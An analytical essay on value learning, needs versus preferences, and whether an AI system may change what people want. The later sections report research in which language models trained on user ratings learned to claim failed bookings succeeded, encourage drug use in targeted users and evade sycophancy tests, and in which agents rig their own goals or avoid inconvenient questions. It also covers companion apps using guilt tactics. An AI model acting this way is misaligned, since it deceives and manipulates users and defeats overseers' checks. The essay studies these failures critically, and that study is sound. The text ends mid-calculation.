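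These examples count against machines that imitate people, but less clearly against machines that serve them. A system might learn that John cheats at cards and hates headaches, and then bring him a painkiller without cheating anyone. A preference theorist needs the premise that machines ought to help people get what they would want if they were well informed. Someone who agrees with Wiggins needs the premise that machines ought to help meet vital needs. The fact that people cheat refutes neither premise, although a well-informed wish to hurt somebody is a serious problem for the preference theorist. Kim and colleagues are still right that either premise needs an argument, and that more observation of John will not provide one.

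Kim and colleagues would let ethics set the conditions an action must meet and use observation to find out whether it meets them. One of their principles is that a person must be able to believe, rationally, that her reasons would still apply if everyone who had those reasons acted on them. A man might steal a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and he could not get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Researchers can study how shopkeepers respond to theft, but that will not show why anyone should accept the test. Kim and colleagues do not defend the principle in detail.

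### What behavioural data leave open

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point to nearly every current method of value learning. When an annotator chooses one answer over another, she may be expressing a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim or a wish to conform. She may also have misunderstood the options, or be trying to influence the system's later behaviour. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri argues that no amount of behavioural data will remove the ambiguity.

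This treats two problems as one. Whether a choice expressed a whim or a commitment is a factual question about the annotator, and researchers can learn something about it by asking her again a month later or changing the wording. That question is related to the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. The is–ought problem would remain even if we knew the choice expressed a lifelong commitment, because people can be deeply committed to things that are wrong.

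Spizzirri also considers designers who avoid deriving values from data by assuming them. Russell, for example, assumes that a person has a payoff function which the machine should maximise, and uses data only to estimate it. Spizzirri thinks this merely moves the gap. That is true, but Hume's point implies that every argument for doing something, including a doctor's argument for prescribing insulin, needs a normative premise. Russell therefore cannot be faulted just for having one. He could be criticised if the premise were false, or if he presented it as a finding about human behaviour.

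Some philosophers hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and that rich enough data about people might help us discover them. Spizzirri answers that even if this is right, we would not know whether a system had found those facts or only our biases. Others, such as Christine Korsgaard, hold that rational procedures construct moral truths. On that view, designers could give the machine a procedure instead of a list of values. But philosophers disagree about the right procedure, and we cannot learn which one to use by observing people. Spizzirri would prefer systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people. These systems face a similar problem, since acquiring a value through a long relationship with users does not show that the value is good.

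### The premise each reading has to add

Both readings can get from Mara's need to a reason for action, but they need different premises to do it.

| | If needs create obligations | If needs are evidence of value |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | Mara needs company | Mara needs company |
| What connects needs to value | A need like hers binds those who can easily meet it | People with a need like hers are usually better off when somebody meets it |
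| What connects value to action | Nothing more is needed | We have a reason to do what makes people better off |

A preference theorist also needs two premises: that satisfying Mara's informed preferences is good for her, and that her good gives other people reasons. The view that needs create obligations therefore has the shortest argument, but that argument depends entirely on one premise. Its defenders cannot test the premise by measurement, but they support it with cases such as the London ring roads, where ignoring it seems to lead to the wrong answer.

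Fumagalli's objection also applies to the evidential premise, which says that needs track what is good for people. This premise looks more testable, but to test it researchers would need an independent idea of what is good for people. Kim and colleagues find the same difficulty in GenEth, a system that learned ethical principles from the judgements of professional ethicists. One could defend the method by saying that ethicists' intuitions usually match the correct principles, but nobody can check this without first knowing those principles, and anyone who knew them would not need the ethicists.

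Hausman's platitudes, such as the claim that illness makes people worse off, are evaluative judgements, so the evidential reading still depends on our being fairly good at making them.

### Why evolution would lead us to the truth about value

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) gives a reason to doubt this. She argues against realists, who hold that some truths about value do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Evaluative attitudes include desires, approval, and the feeling that a situation calls for some response.

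Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures that saw mortal danger as a reason to approach it, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People almost everywhere think they have reason to survive, to look after their children and to return favours. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of these tendencies. Had we evolved more like lions, males might often have felt they had reason to kill another male's young. Street grants that culture and reasoning have also shaped our values, and that her evolutionary account is partly speculative.

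Realists must then explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and drifting with the wind and tides; we could arrive only by luck. Reflection helps less than one might hope, because we can only assess some of our values by relying on others, which evolution has also influenced.

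If there is a relation, the realist has to say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who thought they should feed their children tended to feed them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't involve truths about value. It also explains attitudes that many of us now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. A realist can hardly explain that tendency by saying that outsiders really do matter less.

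The argument affects some claims about needs more than others. A sailor's need for vitamin C is a fact about his body, not an attitude, and doctors can find out what will happen to him without it. Street's argument applies to the further judgement that his death would be bad. It applies more directly to needs that people identify by feeling. Loneliness probably helped keep our ancestors close to people who would feed and defend them. That may explain why Mara feels she needs company, but it gives no reason to think her feeling detects a truth about value that would hold regardless of what anyone cared about.

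However, the argument does not affect every evidential reading. Someone may hold that Mara's present wants are only evidence of what is good for her, and that what is good for her is what she would want if fully informed. Street classes Peter Railton's view, which is of this kind, as antirealist because a person's good would change if her informed desires did. Only those who think value is independent of all such attitudes have to answer Street. Hausman's remarks on welfare are compatible with that position but do not require it.

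In a well-known reply, the realist David Enoch suggests that survival, or something closely connected to it, is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushed our ancestors towards judgements that helped them survive. If survival is good, many of those judgements will be true, even though nobody evolved an ability to detect truths about value. For example, parents came to believe that they should feed their children because feeding them helps the children survive, and the belief is true because survival is good. So the match between our judgements and the truth is not a coincidence, although neither directly explains the other.

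The obvious objection is that evolution would have led us to believe "survival is good" whether or not it was true, so Enoch has used one of the judgements in question to defend the rest. He can answer that we can't check any basic ability without relying on it, just as we use our eyes to test our eyesight. This seems a fair answer to someone who doubts all our values at once. But Enoch's explanation still depends partly on luck, because evolution might have favoured something worthless.

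His reply also best supports needs that help people survive, such as food, water, safety and perhaps company. It gives little support to a need for creation or idleness, which Max-Neef and his co-authors count as fundamental. Hostility to outsiders may have helped our ancestors survive too, so Enoch must appeal to other values to explain why we should resist it.

### Whether John's pain is bad whatever he thinks of it

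Realists often point to pain as bad in itself. If John's headache is bad regardless of anyone's attitudes, at least one fact about his need depends on an independent value. Street answers with a second dilemma, which depends on whether a sensation can be pain if the person who has it doesn't mind it.

Suppose a patient takes a new drug and comes to enjoy the sensation of his broken leg. He still has good reasons to let the leg heal, since he wants to walk, but it is odd to say that the sensation gives him a reason to end it. Evolution also easily explains why nearly all of us dislike such sensations, since an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would not have survived long.

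Suppose instead that a sensation only counts as pain if the person unreflectively takes it as something to avoid or stop. Some evidence suggests that the sensation can occur without this reaction. After certain drugs or operations, patients report having the same sensation as before but no longer being bothered by it. On this definition, they are no longer in pain. Street concludes that the badness of pain depends on our attitudes after all, because minding what we feel is part of being in pain.

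The second half of this argument is less convincing. Street allows that Hitler's depravity depended partly on what Hitler valued, and that a realist can accept this while holding that he was depraved whatever anyone, including Hitler, thought. A realist can treat pain the same way. John's dislike of the sensation is part of what is bad, but it may be an independent truth that it is bad for people to have sensations they can't stand. Street could reply that evolution would have led us to believe this too, but then her case against the realist rests on her original dilemma and not on the nature of pain.

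### Street's own view of value

Street thinks we should give up realism and accept that truths about value depend on the attitudes of creatures that value things. Before there was life, she writes, "nothing was valuable". Animals then began to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive, not because they had recognised value that already existed. One view that avoids her dilemma, she says, is that something is a reason for a person if that person would still judge it to be a reason after testing all their evaluative judgements against each other and against the facts.

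This view is constitutive at the deepest level, but it still gives evidence a large role. People can be wrong about what they have reason to do, because a judgement may fail when they compare it with everything else they care about. Mara's wish to keep talking at midnight would be a fallible sign of what her values support. Street says the right answer to whether we value things because they are valuable, or they are valuable because we value them, is "somewhere in between".

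If a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, John's migraine in Street's example gives his colleague a reason to hand over the tablet only if her values, on reflection, support helping him. Most people's values do. But on this view, someone whose values were perfectly consistent and wholly selfish would have no such reason, and would not be making a mistake. Street mostly discusses whether pain gives a reason to the person who is in pain. Anyone who claims that John's need gives a reason to everyone who could help him has to show either that all of them would endorse helping or that they have this reason whatever their values.

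The theory of evolution does not by itself support Street's view of value over realism either. She also needs the claim that value is a function of our attitudes. She presents this as a hypothesis about what value is, and argues for it on the grounds that it fits the science better than realism does.

### Values as facts about the mind

Several people who work on AI alignment have tried to define human values directly in psychological terms. Such a definition would specify what a system should look for, but its author has to choose which psychological facts count.

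*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) starts from the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning. A reward is what an agent receives now, while the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. To use invented figures, if turning into a certain street leads to fresh bread nine times out of ten, and the bread gives a reward of 10, the street has a value of 9 even though the street itself gives no reward. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that cover previously rewarding situations and that people come to value for their own sake. The brain may store at least part of this value as a good or bad feeling attached to the concept. Someone attacked on a street may later feel afraid just thinking about walking there.

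He lists needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness among the possible sources of reward, along with food, physical pain, emotions and moral intuitions. On this account, needs help to produce values, so knowing what a person needs would help a system find out what she values. By his definition, though, something is one of her values because of the place it has in her mind, so needs are evidence for human values but don't constitute them.

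Sotala thinks this improves on inferring values from choices. In one experiment, children received the treats from whichever tray they did *not* point to. Many three-year-olds understood the rule and still pointed to the tray with more treats, so their choices would suggest that they wanted fewer.

The weaknesses Sotala finds in his own proposal are mostly scientific. It does not yet make new predictions, it does not fully explain why people act against their considered wishes, and it leaves out research on less emotional kinds of moral reasoning. The proposal also has a normative problem. The brain seems to have separate systems for wanting a thing and for liking it, and Sotala mainly uses liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. That choice is sensible, but it rests on his intuition about which values are "truly important", not on neuroscience. His definition also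 allows any concept to become a value, so a racist's warm feelings about segregation would be among the racist's values. Kim and colleagues would point out that this fact about the racist does not show what a machine ought to do.

Another proposal treats the brain's reward signals as evidence people use to learn their own values. People often talk as if they could be wrong about their values. A man may say he thought he wanted to be a lawyer until he tried it. On this account, his boredom at work was evidence about his values. People can also discount misleading evidence. Suppose Mara feels dread whenever her sister rings late at night, but knows this is because a late call once brought news of a death. The dread is therefore weak evidence of whether she values talking to her sister.

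This is an evidential reading, but it treats reward as evidence of something in the person's own mind rather than of an independent realm of value. Critics ask what that something is. A man's desires may change with experience without getting closer to anything that was already there, and then he has changed his values rather than discovered them. Defenders of the proposal accept that they still have to explain what the "real" values are, and that some of our beliefs about our values may correspond to nothing. A man who enjoys hurting people but refuses to do it may say that his pleasure does not reflect his values, as Mara says of her dread. But Mara can point to the phone call that caused her dread, whereas he may be rejecting his pleasure only because he thinks cruelty is wrong. If so, he has used a moral judgement to decide which rewards count as evidence.

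A third proposal would have AI systems look for human values in evolutionary psychology. It defines these values as humans' evolved preferences about outcomes, including the moral intuitions that help people live in groups. The definition is constitutive, but its defenders do not claim that what evolved is good in any deeper sense. They offer conditional advice, for instance that people who don't want humanity to die out should not build machines that would wipe it out. Such advice avoids the is–ought problem because it applies only to people who already have the aim. Like Barry's account of needs, it is instrumental, so all the difficult questions are about the aims.

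Critics reply that humans also evolved to seek dominance and to favour their own tribe, and that a machine with those values would be neither good nor safe. Defenders can restrict the definition to what nearly everyone shares, and add that people also evolved the ability to reflect on their impulses and correct them. The restriction removes some of the worst values but leaves many practical questions unanswered, such as how to weigh individual freedom against the cohesion of a group. The appeal to reflection helps only if we can say which impulses reflection should correct.

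Evolutionary research may still matter to ethics. *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* argues that the fallacy, properly understood, clears the way for an evolutionary approach, because research on how values originate may bear on whether moral claims are valid. Street, for example, uses the origins of our values to cast doubt on one theory of what they are. Research on origins is less useful for choosing between two things that evolution has led us to want. Most people have an evolved taste for sugar and an evolved dislike of being alone. A doctor who advises a diabetic to resist sugar and Mara to take her loneliness seriously is probably right both times. But the doctor's reason is that diabetes and isolation can damage people's health, not that one impulse is more natural than the other.

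## If needs define values, a system can gain by changing them

On the constitutive reading, people's needs or preferences are what make something worth doing, so an AI system that can affect them can affect what is worth doing. Campaigners similarly change who wins an election by winning over enough voters. The system can score well by giving people what they want or need, or by steering them towards something that is easier to give.

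Suppose developers score Mara's assistant by how well her evenings match what she wants from them. The assistant can provide conversation but not a close friend. If it got her to want only conversation, its score would rise. Under the simplest version of the preference theory, the higher score would also be correct, because she would be getting everything she wanted.

### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

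*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child cannot decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, and asks a parent. Either parent will give a definite answer, and the child then pursues the reward function that matches the first answer. The child gets a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's, so the child does better if the answer is "banker".

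Whether she can bring that about depends on what she believes about her parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of hearing "banker" | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 100% from her mother, 0% from her father | Riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% from either | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% from either | Uninfluenceable |

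A learning process is riggable if the learner's own choices can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. A child who knows that her parents disagree picks her career by picking a parent, so she is hardly learning anything. To state this precisely, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions the learner might hold after h. The process is unriggable if

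Σ P(h given the learner's policy) × e(h), summed over all histories, is the same for every policy

When all four combinations are equally likely, this average is half the banker's reward function and half the doctor's, whichever parent the child asks. Her choice of parent can still determine which career is right, although she cannot predict how. Suppose her mother would in fact say "banker" and her father "doctor". Banking becomes the right career if she asks her mother, and medicine if she asks her father, so neither was right before she asked.

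In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function R depends only on what the world is like, and the learner can do no more than find out:

P(R given h) = Σ P(R given the world) × P(the world given h), summed over possible worlds

A child who knows that her parents agree is in this position. Her family already favours one career, and she can find out which by asking either parent.

The child always follows the same rule, to do what the first parent tells her, and only her beliefs differ. A rule can therefore be fairly safe while a system knows little about people but become riggable once the system can predict them. After months of conversation, Mara's assistant might know that at midnight she will ask it to keep talking and at noon she will say she would rather see her friends. If her latest answer sets the goal, the assistant can choose the goal by choosing when to ask, without deceiving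 or pressuring her.

A learner that treats answers as evidence, and updates by Bayes's rule, cannot do this. In the earlier example with invented figures, the probability that the conversations serve Mara fell from 0.5 to 0.25 when she said she would rather be seeing her friends. Had she not said so, it would have risen to about 0.67. The chance of the remark was 40%, so the average result is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.5, the same as before. Listening to her may change the estimate, but the system cannot expect the change to favor one direction. This protection fails if the system ignores its own part in producing the evidence. If it flattered Mara into saying she was happy, and then treated the remark as spontaneous, it could move its estimate in whichever direction it preferred.

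The constitutive reading does not always make learning riggable either. If Mara's good were defined by what she wanted on 1 January, nothing the assistant did in June could change it. The risk arises when the system can still influence the facts that make something valuable.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example on a small simulated grid. The agent starts next to a pile of money, which earns it a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and a stethoscope, which earns it 1 if medicine is. The father stands one square away and the mother two squares away in the other direction. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared a standard agent, whose goal depends on the first answer it hears, with an agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say.

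In one version, both agents know that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent that relies on what the mother would say takes the money at once and scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. Under the standard agent's rule, banking becomes the right career only once she has said it, so that agent first walks to the mother and back, and scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

In another version, both parents would say "doctor" and both agents know this. The standard agent avoids asking. Until it asks, its rule gives the two careers equal weight, so taking the money has a nominal value of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked, it would earn less than 1. But medicine is the right career, so the standard agent's true score is −0.1, while the other agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. An assistant built like the standard agent would have a reason not to ask Mara about her friends if it expected an inconvenient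 answer.

When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects to score 5.2, but its true average is 2.45 because the parents disagree half the time, and it then pursues the wrong career. The other agent takes the longer walk to the mother and averages 5.0.

A learner can even accept a guaranteed loss to steer its goal. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her mother, whichever career is right. If she knows that her parents disagree, she will still ask her mother, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get as a doctor. Yet asking her father would have been better under either reward function alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has this flaw under some relabelling of its reward functions.

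Making the process unriggable does not remove every problem. For example, a coin might decide which colour a chess program plays, with the program scoring a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can arrange to score when its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will score for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

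### The answer people would have given

To fix this, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what people would have said without the system's influence. They compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what it is. An agent told to pursue the goal that will be there in an hour can write its own. An agent told to pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on can still write its own, but gains nothing from it.

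This works for any learning process. The designers choose a default way of behaving, and the goal is whatever the agent would have learned by behaving that way. On the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted.

The drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the system can influence those people. Developers usually want to be able to make changes, since they seldom get a goal right the first time. Designers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely, which is hard.

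The default also involves a choice about values. If the designers had sent the agent to the father by default, his answer would have counted, and nothing in the mathematics favours one parent over the other. The repair also does not distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose a question from the assistant makes Mara realise that she misses her sister. If she would not have done so on her own, a system that aims at what she would have wanted without the assistant's influence has to ignore her discovery.

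### When the person changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve when its own actions can change them. In their model, a person has a separate reward function for each state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's actions can change the world, the person's state of mind or both, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

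In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out not wanting to see them and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at 100. Suppose that the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, and that doing nothing scores 0. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories gives

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

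The system could serve Bob's initial preferences instead. This protects him if he starts out uninterested, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, because by then he may ask for more.

A person's initial preferences can also lead to a life he comes to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but has not tried. If the system motivates him to become one, he will be unhappy for as long as he remains a poet. A system that serves his initial preferences will keep encouraging him despite his unhappiness.

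Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, none of which avoids both bad influence and excessive caution.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Changing them can pay |
| Final | The person's at the end | Changing them can pay even sooner, because earlier objections do not count |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Lock-in, or a life the person comes to hate |
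| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system cannot help anyone develop better preferences, and can still cause harm |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic | The person's now, one step at a time | The system is less capable, and can still learn to offer clickbait |
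| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which set that is |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those the person could come to have, each of which must favour the result over doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They reach this result with small invented examples, so it shows that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the system knows every reward function a person might have and how one leads to another. This assumption strengthens their conclusion, because if the objectives can fail even with that knowledge, better data about people would not solve the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably well without a theory of how to serve someone who is changing.

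Bob's numbers would also fit a boy who hates his first piano lessons and comes to love playing. Most of us would approve of that influence, but the reward functions cannot explain why, because they are the same in both cases. A preference theorist can answer that Bob's later preference rests on false beliefs and the pianist's does not. This is a good answer about Bob, but it helps less with Mara, who could come to prefer the assistant to her friends without believing anything false.

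### Whether needs are harder to change

Some needs are much harder to influence than preferences. A diabetic who needs insulin will still need it whatever an assistant says, and Wiggins's test of entrenchment identifies needs of this kind. A system that aimed only at such needs would have little to gain by changing people, though it might still gain by falsifying the record of whether those needs had been met.

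But people can acquire needs. Someone who takes sleeping tablets every night for months may become unable to sleep without them. Frankfurt argues that needs have moral force when they rest on desires people cannot get rid of, as in addiction. If the assistant made Mara dependent on it in this way, she would have a new need, and other people would have a reason to respond to that need.

Whether the system gains from this depends on how its designers turn needs into a score. If it earns a point for every need it meets, it can earn points by making someone dependent on something and then supplying it. If it loses a point for every unmet need, it gains nothing by doing this. But that scoring rule rewards the system for removing needs or making them easier to meet. It could get Mara so used to its company that being without her friends no longer harmed her, much as deprived people can learn to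 want little.

Frankfurt could fairly reply that his account concerns people who are already dependent and does not justify creating dependence. A driver who knocks down a cyclist has to help him, but that duty does not justify knocking him down. A needs theorist can therefore block the gain by counting the dependence itself as a harm. The system then has to compare Mara's life with how it would have gone without the system, which brings back the counterfactual repair and its drawbacks. It also needs a standard of harm that does not change when Mara's desires do.

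Satisfiers are easier to change than the needs they meet. If Max-Neef and his co-authors are right that the need for affection is the same in every culture, an assistant will not change that need, but it might change what meets it for a particular person. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who receive emotional support from AI revise their view of what AI can offer, and then come to prefer its support to that of other people. Friends are sometimes busy or impatient, and someone used to a listener that is always available may find them less satisfying. She would need affection as much as before, but her friends would meet that need less well.

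### Systems trained on approval

A system that learns from a person's approval may change that approval and nothing else about the person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the settings. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell users it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed, and to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement.

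In a further test, even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged them. It gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the difference.

The usual remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. In the booking task, Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

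Most of these results concern ratings, not needs, since a user who wrongly believes he has a ticket still needs one. The closest case to changing a person is a task in which simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They tested no real users, and training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to show whether a model would learn to change people gradually.

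A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company began releasing on 24 April and began withdrawing on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

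Before the release, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called this the wrong decision. If users' approval had determined what was good for them, the decision would not have been a mistake. A defender of *informed* preferences could say that users would have liked the model less had they known how readily it agreed with everyone. The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the model's behaviour, because OpenAI had combined several changes and gave only an early assessment of each. Four days was also too short to show whether the model had changed what anyone wanted.

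*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that sycophancy affects people's judgement. In the study, 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of its three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic version judged themselves about 25% more in the right than the others, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

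The same replies raised the model's ratings and changed what people thought they owed someone else. A developer who trained on those ratings would reinforce both effects, even if nobody intended the change in judgement. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation, so their results do not show how long the effect lasted or what people did afterwards.

### Whether chatbots create dependence

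Some products appear to target users' reluctance to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as appeals to guilt. These tactics significantly increased engagement. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their AI companions often expressed needs and made them feel responsible. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him or was only there because he met some need of hers. If expressing a need were enough to create an obligation, a chatbot could create one by producing a sentence. A needs theorist can deny that the sentence creates an obligation, since on Wiggins's account only something that could be harmed has needs, but the user may still act as though she had one.

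Keeping people in a conversation is different from making them need it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. After adjusting for participants' starting levels, the study found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end (β = 0.03), spent less time with other people (β = −0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (β = 0.10).

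Participants chose how long to talk, so these are correlations. Someone who was becoming lonelier for other reasons might well have talked for longer. The random assignment does support causal claims about the type of chatbot. Voice users were less dependent than text users who spent the same time on the chatbot, but voice also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for time when the treatment changed it can distort the comparison. Emotional dependence also started low, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week.

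*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* treats this trial as the most direct evidence that using AI for support shifts people's later preferences towards it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how participants' preferences would have developed without one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that comes closer to testing the mechanism. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The friendlier versions, for example, expressed more emotion and showed more interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for a month of short weekday conversations.

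At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. But people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. These versions left people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but that effect shrank over the month. By the end, they had brought no measurable benefit in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. Of all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of one that avoids relationships, one more person joins this group.

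This is strong evidence that a system's behaviour can change what people later want from AI. The relationship-seeking versions were most appealing at the start, which suggests why a system trained on immediate ratings might learn such behaviour. But the researchers set the model's behaviour, so the trial does not show a system learning to change people to score better.

It also does not show that participants acquired needs in Frankfurt's sense. They would have such needs only if they could not give up the desire and would be harmed by going without. Sadness at the end of a conversation is at most a sign of this. Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT users became less lonely without AI assistants, which suggests that most of them did not need the assistants for company. People who rely on a companion app might respond differently.

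The newest studies of such people are suggestive but don't establish what causes what. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people who used it this way had less human contact. But losing touch with friends might also lead someone to keep using a companion app. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, although the researchers used a statistical correction for dropouts.

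Another trial counts against assuming that AI companions are especially habit-forming. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Three weeks may be too short for attachment to develop, but researchers who find people returning to a chatbot need a comparison like this before they attribute the habit to companionship.

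Researchers and users also disagree about what dependence is. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults on average disagreed with the statements that existing scales use to measure dependence on AI. Even those who called themselves dependent gave a median answer of only 2.5 out of 5 to the statement that they always need chatbots to be available. They may depend on AI in ways the scales miss, such as relying on it for everyday tasks, or they may mean something weaker by the word. A developer who wants to know whether its assistant has created a need would learn more by observing how volunteers manage without it.

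## If needs are evidence, a system can conclude that it knows better

If what is good for Mara does not depend on what she wants, a system that aims at her good gains nothing by changing her wants, just as a doctor cannot treat a fever by cooling the thermometer. But the system also has less reason to listen to her. What she says is only one source of evidence, and enough other evidence can outweigh it. As the system gets better at reading her, it may find more reasons to act against what she says.

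### The assistance game

Russell's proposal for beneficial machines rests on the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as follows:

1. At the start, chance selects the person's reward function. She sees it and the robot does not, though both know how likely each possibility was.
2. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose an action, and see what the other chose.
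3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on her reward function.

The robot always tries to do as well as possible by the person's standard, and it improves as it learns what that standard is. A robot that watches people head for the kitchen every morning should therefore learn to make coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself. The person's reward function also stays the same, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

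Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are concerned with preferences, but the mathematics would be the same if the hidden function described Mara's well-being or her unmet needs. In each case, the robot treats what she does as evidence of something that already existed.

The person has a reason to make this evidence clearer, even if what she makes is then worth slightly less to her. In one of their examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would learn only that she preferred paperclips, and might well make 90 of them, worth 0.52 × 90 = 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each,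 worth 50.

### When it pays to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot gains by letting a person decide. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or say what it plans to do and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. This game is the source of the result Russell reports, that the robot never loses by waiting if the person always chooses what is better for her. It gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her.

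People make mistakes, however, and these change the result. Suppose Mara's assistant infers that she needs company and considers inviting her sister to stay. Using invented figures, say the visit is worth +10 to Mara with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the assistant asks her, she gives the wrong answer with probability e.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

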